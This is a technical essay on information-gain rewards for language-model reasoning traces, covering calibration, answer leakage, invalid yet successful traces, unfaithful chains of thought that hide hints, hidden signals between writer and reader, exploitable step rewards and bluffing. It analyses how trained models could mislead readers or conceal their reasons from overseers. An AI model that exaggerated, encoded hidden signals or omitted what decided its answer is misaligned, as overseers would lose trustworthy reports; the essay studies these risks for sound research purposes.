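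Scoring rules were made for people, who can work out which report will score best given what they believe. A training algorithm has no access to the model's beliefs and reinforces reports that scored well. If a model is sure of answers that are right only 80% of the time, RLCR will push it to state 80% confidence. That report is well calibrated, but it is honest only if the model's belief changes too.

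The training algorithm also has to preserve the scoring rule's guarantee. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show that GRPO breaks it by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B with a logarithmic reward to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a given trait of a cell. Expected calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, while accuracy was nearly the same.

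This happens because rewards vary more after some outcomes than after others. Once a model mostly predicts "yes", its rewards vary more when the outcome is "no", so GRPO divides the penalties for overconfidence by a larger standard deviation. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to more than two outcomes. For large groups, training behaves as if it divided each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. If rewards vary twice as much under "no" as under "yes", a justified forecast of 80% for "yes" becomes a target of about 89%. RLCR and RLP don't divide rewards by their standard deviation.

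Even with a sound algorithm, a model can only learn from the confidence levels it tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three untrained models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B had a lower ECE but was no better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues did see a small improvement in separating right from wrong answers with the same model on HotpotQA. Wang and colleagues got better results by first training the models on examples that covered the whole range of confidence, which suggests that the weakness is in the training, not the scoring rule.

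### Only the reader's forecast earns the reward

RLCR is a favorable case because the model outputs the probability that the rule scores. An information-gain reward instead scores the reader's probability, and the trace might not contain a probability.

Band, Li and colleagues made the dependence on a reader explicit before RLP, in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). They rewarded each paragraph a model wrote with the log-probability that a reader relying on it gave to the correct answer to a related question. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text leads the reader to calibrated forecasts, so the same text can be calibrated for one reader and not for another.

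What should a writer do to earn the most? Let *b* be the writer's belief about the target. Averaging the information-gain reward over this belief, and adding and subtracting Σ *b*(*y*) log *b*(*y*), gives

writer's expected reward = KL(*b*, reader without the trace) − KL(*b*, reader with the trace)

The first term depends only on the reader's initial belief, so the writer can't affect it. The second term is how far the writer falls short of the maximum expected reward, and it is zero when the trace brings the reader to the writer's own belief. Because the logarithmic rule is proper, it gives the writer an incentive to instill that belief in the reader. Any two traces that leave the reader with the same forecast get the same reward, whether they contain a valid proof, a false proof or a slogan.

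Ye and colleagues divide an ordinary forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from stating something other than what its evidence supports. They trained a model to search for news and state probabilities for future events, and found that both gaps narrowed. With an information-gain reward, the reporting gap is instead the difference between what the writer's evidence supports and what the reader ends up believing. A writer can close that gap with a false sentence if a true one would not move the reader's belief far enough.

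In most of these methods the reader and the writer are the same network, which has only one probability for the target after the trace. That probability is not necessarily a good record of how sure the model was before it wrote the answer down, because it depends on the text the network has just written, and a model that has written down an answer tends to repeat it. Damani and colleagues tested the average probability of the answer's tokens as a measure of confidence in a model trained on correctness alone. On HotpotQA this measure was far too confident, with an ECE of 0.36, which they attribute to the model having already committed to an answer in its reasoning.

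### Exaggerating to a cautious reader

Return to the yes/no question with even odds. The writer's evidence points to "yes", and the writer believes "yes" with a probability of 80%. It says so, but the reader is cautious and moves only from 50% to 65%. The writer's expected reward is

0.8 × log(0.65/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.35/0.5) = 0.139 nats

If the writer could bring the reader to 80%, it would expect 0.193 nats. The difference of 0.054 nats is the KL divergence from 80% to 65%. How much the writer has to overstate depends on how the reader discounts the writer's claims. If the reader shrinks the stated log-odds by a constant factor, the writer has to claim about 96% to bring the reader to 80%.

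| Trace | Reader's probability of "yes" | Writer's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| "80% likely", partly believed | 65% | 0.139 nats |
| "96% likely", an overstatement | 80% | 0.193 nats |
| "80% likely", with true evidence that convinces the reader | 80% | 0.193 nats |
| A show of certainty that the reader accepts | 99% | −0.236 nats |

True evidence that convinces the reader earns as much as the overstatement. But the reward gives the writer no reason to prefer true evidence, and writing a larger number may be easier than writing a better argument. The reward does limit exaggeration, because a writer that pushes the reader's belief well past its own loses in expectation. This is why a show of certainty has a negative expected reward.

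A gullible reader gives the writer an incentive to understate. Suppose the reader moves to 95% on hearing "80%", and multiplies the log odds of every stated probability by the same factor. A writer who believes 80% then does best by claiming about 66%. In both cases the statement that scores best corrects for the reader's error, so the writer has an incentive to be honest only if the reader takes honest statements at face value.

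A reader that learns would in turn correct for the writer's distortion. Ban (2018) notes in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* that anyone who knows how another participant distorts its reports should compensate for it. The reader would then treat "96%" as 80%, and the pair would predict as well as an honest pair. An overseer who took the trace literally would still get the wrong number. JEPO allows more of this learning than RLP does because it trains the reader directly.

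### Writers who know the target and writers who must guess

The reward limits exaggeration only when the writer is unsure of the target. If the writer already knows that the target is "yes", every push towards "yes" raises the reward, up to 0.693 nats when the reader is certain. Moving the reader to 99% gives a writer with an 80% belief an average reward of −0.236 nats, but it gives the informed writer 0.683 nats every time. The informed writer therefore has no reason to express doubt, or to give an argument if simply stating the answer moves the reader as far.

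In RLP and the methods that use reference answers, the writer normally has to guess the answer. A writer that can't tell which of two answers is right can't gain, on average, by making the reader sure of one of them.

A writer may be better informed because, for example, the answer leaked into its prompt or the training method deliberately supplied part of the solution. In *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026), the model continues from the opening of a correct solution, and the program falls back on the reference solution if the continuation fails. That method checks whether the answer is correct, so it doesn't reward persuasion. But if it were combined with an information-gain reward, the same help would make it less risky for the writer to push the reader strongly toward an answer.

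A capable model may also work out the answer before it writes anything, as GPT-6 Astra can on some competition problems. If the reader is the same network, it will usually give the answer a high probability even without the trace, which leaves little reward to gain. But if the reader is a weaker model that hasn't worked out the answer, the writer can get a large reward for any text that leads the reader to give that answer a high probability.

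RLP also rewards the writer for conveying what it believes the document says next, even when that is false. If the next words claim that 391 is prime, a writer that foresees this gets the highest reward by leading the reader to expect "prime", even if it knows that 391 is 17 × 23. When the target is a reference answer, predicting the target and predicting the truth are the same as long as the reference is correct.

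### What a shared interest in accuracy secures

Within these limits, a writer trained with an information-gain reward never expects to gain from the reader's mistakes, whereas a salesman can inform a customer and still profit from some of the customer's mistakes. Judging by its own beliefs, the writer always expects a lower reward for a trace that leaves the reader with a worse forecast of the target than another trace would have. It also expects a lower reward if it withholds evidence that would have improved the forecast.

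This common interest makes honesty an optimal policy, provided that an honest trace brings the reader to the writer's belief. No other trace then earns more, although many might earn the same. The condition is more plausible when the reader understands the words in their ordinary sense and trusts them to the right degree. It concerns only the reader's resulting belief about the target, so even an optimal trace could misstate the writer's reasons for its answer.

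Band and colleagues took several steps that help meet the condition. They first sampled many paragraphs on each topic from Llama 2 7B, had another model summarize them with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama on the summaries. So "I estimate with 75% confidence" already had roughly its usual meaning when the reward training began. They used models as the reader, trained to imitate the forecasts that a larger language model made based on the paragraph. They also penalized the writer for drifting from its starting point, to keep it from learning to exploit errors in the imitation.

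They then tested the paragraphs on people who were told to ignore what they already knew. On trivia questions, people who read the trained model's paragraphs made better calibrated forecasts than people who read paragraphs from a version trained for factual correctness, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the advantage extended to science questions and to biographies, a task the model was not trained on. These results show that a reward on the reader's forecast can teach a model to express uncertainty in words that people understand. The reward alone would not have required the words to have their ordinary meaning, but the training used that meaning from the start.

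## How a trace can help without being true

An information-gain reward depends only on the reader's forecast, so the writer can use any sentences that improve that forecast. A trace can raise the probability the reader assigns to the target by restating the answer, by carrying a signal that only the reader understands, by reaching the answer through invalid steps, or by leaving out what decided the answer. Researchers have studied all four, but mostly in models not trained with an information-gain reward.

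### Restating the answer

A writer that believes 391 is not prime can show that 391 = 17 × 23 or just state "not prime". Both traces earn the same reward if the reader trusts the writer, but the second gives a person no reasoning to check.

Most traces contain some reasoning followed by a conclusion. Once the trace states the conclusion, the reader can copy it and largely ignore the reasoning. The reasoning still matters indirectly, because a writer that has worked through the problem will state the right answer more often. But a careful derivation and a careless one receive about the same reward if they end in the same answer.

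This problem is older than reasoning models. Around 2020, researchers scored the short explanations that people or models gave for their answers. They tested whether an explanation helped a second model predict the answer. Explanations that merely restated the answer scored well, so researchers designed three measures to subtract the benefit of restating it.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had an observer model predict another model's output. They counted each prediction as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and defined an explanation's gain as the observer's score with the explanation and the question minus its score with the question alone. An explanation leaks, in their sense, if the observer can predict the output from the explanation without seeing the question. Their measure, LAS, is

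LAS = ½ × (average gain of leaking explanations + average gain of non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 50 percentage points, while the other ten raise it by 10 points. The plain average gain is 46 points, but LAS is 30 because it gives the two groups equal weight, however many explanations each contains. Hase and colleagues didn't want to exclude leaking explanations, since a leak isn't necessarily a fault. A good proof, for example, leaks if it ends by stating what it has proved. Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and 97% of the time on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

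Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, used log-probabilities and a different baseline. They turned each question and its answer into a bare statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", and measured what the explanation added to it:

REV = log *q*(*y* | bare statement, explanation) − log *q*(*y* | bare statement)

This information-gain reward measures how much an explanation adds for a reader that already has the answer, so an explanation that only repeats the answer should score about zero.

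Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tried instead to make the reader ignore the leak. They first trained a small, simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and marked the words that most affected its predictions. They chose a small model because it can pick up on a giveaway word but can't follow an argument. Another model then rewrote the marked words to suit each possible answer, so that "The answer is True" also appeared as "The answer is False" while the correct answer stayed the same. They then trained the reader on all the versions, with a penalty that pushed it to predict equally well on each, so that it learned not to rely on the marked words. The RORA score is this reader's log-probability for the correct answer minus that of a reader that doesn't see the explanation.

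Jiang and colleagues compared the measures on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts. One question was whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the human explanation was "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses." For each question, they also produced an announcement (here, "The answer is True"), a combination of the explanation and the announcement, and a bare statement of the answer (here, that Chuck Norris could ride a horse). The table gives the average scores.

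| Explanation | Plain information gain | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.121 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Announcement | 0.673 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |
| Facts and announcement | 0.673 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Bare statement | 0.505 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |

A reader that starts at even odds can gain at most 0.693 nats, so the announcement's plain information gain was close to the maximum. Adding the facts to it did not raise the score. LAS is undefined in two rows because every explanation of those kinds leaked, leaving no non-leaking group to average. REV scored the announcement above the facts. On a yes/no question, the bare statement already gives the answer away, so REV has little left to measure. Only RORA scored the facts well above the announcement and gave them almost the same score whether or not the announcement followed.

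Jiang and colleagues note that RORA doesn't test whether an explanation is factual, so a false claim that supports the right answer could score as well as a true one. RORA's correlation with human ratings of individual explanations was also only 0.36, though REV's was far lower, at 0.05.

The plain information gain did better on explanations that nobody had tampered with. When four language models wrote the explanations, it ranked the models in the same order as human judges, with GPT-4 first and Flan-T5 last. The leak caused problems when someone planted it, but training could produce similar leaks on its own because it reinforces whatever raises the score.

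Recent studies of long traces use a simpler method and look for the place where the trace first states the answer. For competition mathematics, *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) searches the text for the number. For other tasks, it has a language model find the passage, with instructions not to solve the problem or piece together partial hints. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the share of traces that state the correct answer in their first 20%. It compares models trained on traces whose writer had seen the answer with models trained on traces whose writer had not. On new mathematics problems, between 45% and 49% of the first group's traces stated the correct answer that early, compared with about 36% of the second group's. The first group also wrote longer traces and solved fewer problems.

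The position of the answer in a trace is easy to measure, but it is only a rough sign of quality. A writer can state a guess early and then check it properly, or have the answer from the start and hold it back until the end.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that another model can solve them more easily. It penalizes a rewrite for leaking the answer if the rewrite makes the correct answer too predictable to a judge model, compared with the original question. An information-gain reward would reward the same increase in predictability. The penalty makes sense for a rewritten question, which shouldn't contain the answer, but a reasoning trace has to reach the answer eventually.

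### Signals that only the reader understands

In the yes/no question, reversed reports were as useful as honest ones to a reader that knew to reverse them. Any other convention would work as well if the writer and reader shared it. A person would read the words literally and might not notice that they conveyed anything else. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that models learn to hide a given message more easily than to reason in hidden form. The risk of a hidden code is therefore greater when the writer already knows the answer than when it needs the trace to work it out.

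### Invalid steps that lead to the right answer

A trace can also attempt a derivation and get it wrong. If it still ends at the right answer, or helps the reader get there, it earns as much reward as a valid one. A person who sees a fluent series of steps may assume that the answer follows from them. Measuring how often traces contain such errors is hard because programs can't reliably check reasoning in ordinary language. Two studies avoided this difficulty by training small models from scratch on artificial problems where a program can check every step.

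In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path from a start to a goal in mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The training traces recorded each step of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising-looking cells first. One model learned from 500,000 mazes with correct traces. Another learned from the same mazes and correct paths, but each maze was paired with a trace from a different maze.

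On new mazes of the kind used in training, the model trained on correct traces solved 79.9%. The model trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%, although none of its traces was valid. A model trained without traces solved 10.0%. In a second version of the experiment, which used mazes made by placing walls at random, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1% and the model trained on correct traces solved 56.2%. Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces, using a smaller training set. As the share of swapped traces rose, accuracy fell and then recovered. They suggest that consistent traces matter more than correct ones.

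They then trained the models further with GRPO. The model that had learned from correct traces of random-wall mazes improved its accuracy on such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but its share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. With the other kind of maze, accuracy rose by about ten points and almost all traces remained valid. So reinforcement learning can improve answers while making traces less valid, but it doesn't always.

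Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran a similar experiment on artificial grade-school mathematics. A typical problem is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh, given the number of manatees in the marsh and the number of each organ in a manatee. Each sentence of the trace names a quantity and calculates it from earlier ones. All results are remainders after division by 23. A program checks that the trace defines every quantity before using it, uses the right inputs, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the required quantity.

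The study trained models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. Besides correct and swapped traces, it used traces whose opening sentences were scrambled into an unreadable block. Because whole sentences were scrambled, the "10%" and "30%" versions lost 21% and 29% of their text on average. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Training trace | 1 to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
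|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Even the model trained only on correct traces often wrote invalid ones when the problems became harder. Of its correct answers, 0.5% came with an invalid trace on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% on those with 20 and 31.6% on those with 23. At 23 operations, slightly more than half of these invalid traces passed every grammar and arithmetic check. They failed only when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity.

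The 31.6% partly reflects the artificial arithmetic. With only 23 possible values, different quantities often share a value, and multiplying a wrong value by zero removes the error. These two coincidences explain the right answers in 353 of the 384 traces that failed only the comparison with the problem. They would presumably be rarer in ordinary arithmetic. Most of the other invalid traces didn't follow the required format, which a person would notice.

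### Why swapped traces helped in mazes but not in mathematics

Both studies found that a correct answer doesn't guarantee a valid trace, but their results differ for traces that belong to another problem. In the mazes, such traces worked at least as well as correct ones and far better than none, while in the mathematics problems they were slightly worse than none. On the mathematics problems, the model with swapped traces solved almost every problem of up to four operations, but only 37% of those with ten and 20% of those with fifteen. On longer problems it scored 16% to 18%, barely more than the roughly 15% it would have scored by always answering zero.

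Puduppully and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the maze study, suggest that the problems became harder in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes had a different layout on a grid of the same size, whereas the harder mathematics problems required more steps in sequence. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument for monitoring traces, which is that models need the trace for some tasks because they can do only a few steps in sequence without relying on what they write.

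The explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it directly. It also does not explain why an irrelevant trace helped so much in the mazes, where the model without traces did badly even on familiar layouts.

The scrambled traces show that useful content doesn't have to be readable. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled, the model still solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model without traces. All the numbers and names were still present, in random order. The first step of a trace also has to start from a number that the problem states, so scrambling the opening may destroy little of the calculation.

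### Shortcuts in large models

Both studies used models with fewer than 400 million parameters. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers that leading models had reached by invalid methods. They counted a solution as "hacked" if it replaced an essential step with guessing, enumeration or numerical search. Experts labelled 300 solutions, and the researchers used these labels to develop a panel of language models that judged the rest. The panel flagged 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers, depending on which model wrote them. Hacking rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

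These figures cover more than invalid reasoning. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the sixth root of the product, tested nearby numbers and found six primes that multiplied to the right value. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was supposed to test. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves the answer is right. An overseer who wants true reasons would have no grounds to object to that trace. The panel also agreed with the experts only about 75% of the time, so its percentages are rough.

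Other cases are more worrying for an overseer, such as when a model recalls a chemical compound and checks only that it fits some of the data. When the researchers told a model to avoid shortcuts and let it decline to answer, its accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 41.2% to 35.2%, so many of the lost points had apparently depended on shortcuts. An information-gain reward would have rewarded those shortcuts, because a well-chosen guess is more often right than no answer.

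### Leaving out what decided the answer

A trace can be valid throughout and still hide why the model gave its answer. One example is the factorization of 391 written by a model that had copied "not prime" from an answer key. An information-gain reward gives the writer little reason to mention the key. If the reader sees the same prompt, its forecast without the trace already takes the key into account. If the reader doesn't see the prompt, the factorization is as convincing as an admission that the answer was copied. The reward does penalize the writer for following a wrong key, provided that the target is the correct answer, but a person reading the trace would still not learn that the model had used a key.

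Researchers usually test for such omissions by planting a hint in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes tests from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), the hint was a user's tentative suggestion of the correct answer. The study collected cases in which a model was wrong without the hint and right with it, then excluded traces that referred to the hint, which removed only three.

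*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. The researchers asked 15 models with downloadable weights for opinions on questions such as whether a county board should resettle Afghan refugees, and included a cue about the user's leanings. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, as it might when an assistant looks up someone's email. It was either a plain summary of the user's preference ("explicit") or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

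For answers that matched the cue, the researchers checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user, not just a mention of the cue. All 15 models recorded this decision more often when the cue was explicit and when it came from the user's message. The gap between user messages and tool outputs ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Answers that matched the cue with no such decision in the trace made up a larger share of all counted answers when the cue came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

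Instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in openness about cues between user messages and tool outputs in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the models where it narrowed, this was mainly because they became less open about cues in user messages. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning made little difference.

Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. When it saw both the trace and the answer, it scored a randomly chosen tailored answer above a randomly chosen untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was one or two percentage points better than seeing the answer alone when the cue was in a user message, and not clearly better when the cue came from a tool.

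Some of these apparent omissions may be coincidences. Each question came with cues for either side, and only 43% to 58% of the answers followed the cue, so a model may have reached the user's view without being influenced. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without a cue. The rates also depend on the judge. A second judge model found more recorded decisions in every model's traces, but both judges found the same overall pattern.

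Other tests can also reveal what a trace omits. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) cuts a trace short at various points, makes the model answer immediately, and checks how early the answer earns the reward. A model that exploits a loophole can often earn the reward even when its trace is cut near the start, although the full trace may appear to work through the problem and correct its own mistakes. A hint may also take effect before the model writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Before the first word of the trace, the probe predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole trace.

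These tests use cues that a model can follow without any written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do the task. A trace is therefore more likely to leave out an opinion, a hint or a copied answer than a long calculation.

### How much of this applies to information-gain training

These results show that a trace can help without being true, but not how often an information-gain reward would produce such traces. The maze and mathematics models learned mainly by imitating traces that researchers gave them. The omission tests used models as their developers had trained them, and people or prompted models wrote most of the explanations in the RORA study.

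The evidence about restated answers applies most directly to this reward, because the plain information gain in Jiang and colleagues' comparison has the same formula. That measure scored a statement of the answer far above the facts. In RLP and most related methods, however, the model has to find the answer before it can state it, so the reward still favors useful reasoning.

In early related work, Hase and colleagues trained models to write explanations that helped an observer predict an output, and penalized explanations that gave the output away by themselves. This improved LAS in some settings, but LAS doesn't measure whether an explanation is true.

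The maze results after reinforcement learning are also relevant to VeriFree, because its reward is on average the same as a reward for correct answers and so gives a writer no more reason to keep its steps valid. The logarithmic reward also gives no added reason, though nobody has shown that it would lead to the same decline in validity.

The mathematics results are more encouraging. On problems that needed many steps, traces from another problem were useless, so an information-gain reward would instead have favored traces with relevant calculations, including some that no person could read.

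*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) trains a model to locate things in images and, like RLPR, scores each trace by the average token probability of the reference answer. It doesn't use the probability of the model's own answer, because that probability mainly measures whether the answer agrees with the trace and would reward confident mistakes. A second reward is highest when the trace supports the reference answer and the model's own answer is accurate. This ties the trace more closely to the answer, but the method uses no labels for the reasoning, so a trace could score well on both rewards by stating the right location without giving a reason.

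Researchers could fairly easily measure how an information-gain reward affects validity. The programs that checked the maze and mathematics traces don't depend on how a model was trained, so they could train the same small models with this reward and count the invalid steps.

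## Paying for each step: lessons from prediction markets

The rewards so far were for whole traces, which leaves the training algorithm to guess which steps helped. One remedy is to measure the reader's forecast after every step and reward each step for the change. Write *q*ₜ for the probability that the reader gives the target after step *t*, and *q*₀ for its probability before the trace. Step *t* then earns

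*r*ₜ = log *q*ₜ − log *q*ₜ₋₁

Economists know this payment from prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event and the price serves as a forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version, the market scoring rule, in which traders take turns replacing the current forecast with their own. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion*). With the logarithmic score, this payment equals *r*ₜ. A step in a trace earns this reward only through its effect on the reader's forecast, so the writer still has an incentive to correct for a gullible or cautious reader.

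### Why the intermediate forecasts cancel

Adding up the rewards for a trace of *T* steps gives

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T = log *q*_T − log *q*₀

The score of every forecast between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these scores cancel in the total. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, explain this from the market operator's point of view. Each trader pays the score of the previous report, which is what the previous trader receives. The operator therefore pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last. For a yes/no question that starts at 50%, that is at most 0.693 nats, regardless of the number of trades.

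Suppose the correct answer is "yes", and a trace first misleads the reader from 50% to 20% and then brings it to 90%. The first step loses 0.916 nats and the second gains 1.504, for a total of 0.588. A trace that takes the reader straight from 50% to 90% also totals 0.588. A single writer that receives the full sum therefore gains nothing by misleading the reader first and correcting it later. This is also true if the writer is unsure of the answer, because its expected total depends only on the reader's final probability.

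The rewards for the individual steps add up to the information-gain reward for the whole trace. A false claim in the second line therefore doesn't lower the total if a later line undoes its effect on the reader. Splitting the reward into steps can help the algorithm learn, but it adds no reason to write true steps.

### Payments that do not cancel

Small changes to the formula can destroy the cancellation. The table compares three traces when the correct answer is "yes".

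| Payment for the trace | 50% → 20% → 90% | 50% → 90% → 90% | 50% → 60% → 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sum | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.182 |
| Gains only, losses count as zero | 1.504 | 0.588 | 0.182 |
| Second step discounted by a factor of 0.9 | 0.437 | 0.588 | 0.182 |
| Steps divided by the trace's largest step | 0.391 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trace's average step subtracted from each step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

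Rewarding only gains is the most dangerous change. A designer may do this to encourage progress without punishing exploration, but the misleading trace then gets more than twice the reward of the direct one, and every further swing down to 20% and back to 90% adds another 1.504 nats.

If only gains are rewarded, the writer can increase its expected reward by moving the reader back and forth, even without knowing the answer. Suppose the reader starts at 50% and the writer believes "yes" with a probability of 80%. Moving the reader straight to 80% has an expected reward of 0.376 nats. Going through 20% first raises that to 1.203 nats, because one of the two moves earns a reward whichever answer is correct. Rewarding only gains also encourages false certainty, since moving the reader directly to 100% has an expected reward of 0.555 nats. RLPR also sets negative values to zero, but only for the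 trace as a whole, so it gives no incentive to move the reader back and forth.

Discounting has a different effect. Many reinforcement learning methods multiply a reward by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. With *L*ₜ = log *q*ₜ, the discounted sum is

γᵀ⁻¹*L*_T − *L*₀ + (1 − γ)(*L*₁ + γ*L*₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²*L*_T₋₁)

Every intermediate forecast now affects the total reward through a proper score, so misleading the reader early lowers the writer's reward, as it should. But the writer also gets a higher reward for bringing the reader to its final view as soon as possible, for example by announcing the answer in the first line and giving the reasons afterwards. A designer who needs discounting can reward γ*L*ₜ − *L*ₜ₋₁ instead, which makes the intermediate forecasts cancel again.

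Normalizing step rewards within each trace can remove information about how far the whole trace moved the reader. If the program divides by the largest step reward, a trace that moves the reader to 60% earns as much as one that moves it to 90%. If it subtracts the average, every trace earns the same total, and the rewards show only how credit is divided among the steps.

That division also matters without normalizing. If each step is credited with all the rewards from that step onwards, the second step in the misleading trace receives 1.504 nats and the first 0.588. The second step receives more because it starts from a worse forecast, which it can't change. Training compares it with other ways of continuing from the same point, so the starting forecast cancels out on average and the step gets no bonus for following a bad start.

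The other option is to credit each step only with its own gain, which is the extreme case of discounting, with γ = 0. Suppose a trace tests whether 17 divides 391. It first notes that 17 × 20 = 340, which leaves 51, and then that 51 = 17 × 3. The first step may not change the reader's belief, so it earns nothing, although the second step depends on it. A bare guess can earn its reward immediately. Crediting steps separately therefore favors text that affects the reader immediately over text that prepares a later step.

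### Step rewards in practice

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses step rewards to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users who are wrong. Its method, SMART, first collects traces with a tree search that tries more continuations where the model is less certain. It then trains the model on these traces with a reward for each step and another reward of 1 if the final answer is correct.

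The step reward is the fall in the entropy of the model's distribution over answers. Entropy is the average of −log *q*(*y*) when *y* is drawn from *q*. On a yes/no question, it is 0.693 nats at even odds and zero at certainty. If the model's probabilities are correct, the fall in entropy equals, on average, the gain in the log-probability of the correct answer. In a single case the two can differ greatly, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right. A trace that starts at 50% on the correct answer gets the same total reward whether it ends at 10% or 90%. In the misleading trace above, the step from 50% to 20% on the correct answer gets a reward of 0.193 nats.

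The reward for a correct final answer partly makes up for this. But a model that can't tell which of two answers is right has the same chance of earning that reward whether it stays at 50% or becomes certain, and becoming certain brings another 0.693 nats. Beigi and colleagues also normalize the step rewards across each trace, so even the entropy changes need not add up to the total change over the trace. They do credit each step with all the rewards that follow it.

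SMART nevertheless worked well on the paper's chosen measure. When users challenged correct answers, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 57.8% to 13.2%. After SMART training it was 59.6%, compared with 45.2% after GRPO and 43.6% for a tree search that used only the correctness of the final answer. The SMART-trained model also accepted 79.6% of valid corrections, compared with 50.2% after GRPO, so it hadn't just learned to refuse to change its answers.

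It is hard to tell how much of this came from the step reward, because SMART also changed the search. When Beigi and colleagues replaced the search with picking the best of several sampled traces, accuracy was only 44.6%. They measured the truth of the answers but not of the steps. The search also found very short traces, which give an overseer less to check. On Qwen2.5, successful traces averaged about four steps of 18 tokens each, compared with seven steps of 54 tokens each for ordinary step-by-step prompting.

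*Think or Not?* (2025) uses similar quantities to decide when a model should stop reasoning. After each step, it measures the entropy over candidate answers and the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. (The printed formula for the second measure has its sign reversed, so helpful steps come out negative.) In QwQ-32B traces that led to correct answers, entropy generally fell and the probability of the correct answer rose. Stopping once entropy was low enough cut token use by about half across six benchmarks, while average accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points.

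On ProntoQA, a reasoning benchmark with two possible answers per question, entropy rose and then fell. The paper suggests that the early steps made the model consider more possibilities and reduced its overconfidence. If so, those steps were useful, but rewarding each step only for its own reduction in entropy would have trained the model not to write them.

### Several writers: bluffing

In a market the payments go to different people, and a trader can profit from someone else's loss. Suppose Alice trades first and third and Bob trades second. The correct answer is "yes", and Alice has good evidence for it, but she lowers the forecast from 50% to 20%. Bob takes this as evidence for "no" and lowers the forecast to 10%. Alice then raises it to 90%. She loses 0.916 nats on her first trade and gains 2.197 on her second, a total of 1.281, while Bob loses 0.693. Together they earn 0.588, which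 is what Alice would have earned alone by moving the forecast straight from 50% to 90%, so her extra profit comes entirely from Bob's loss.

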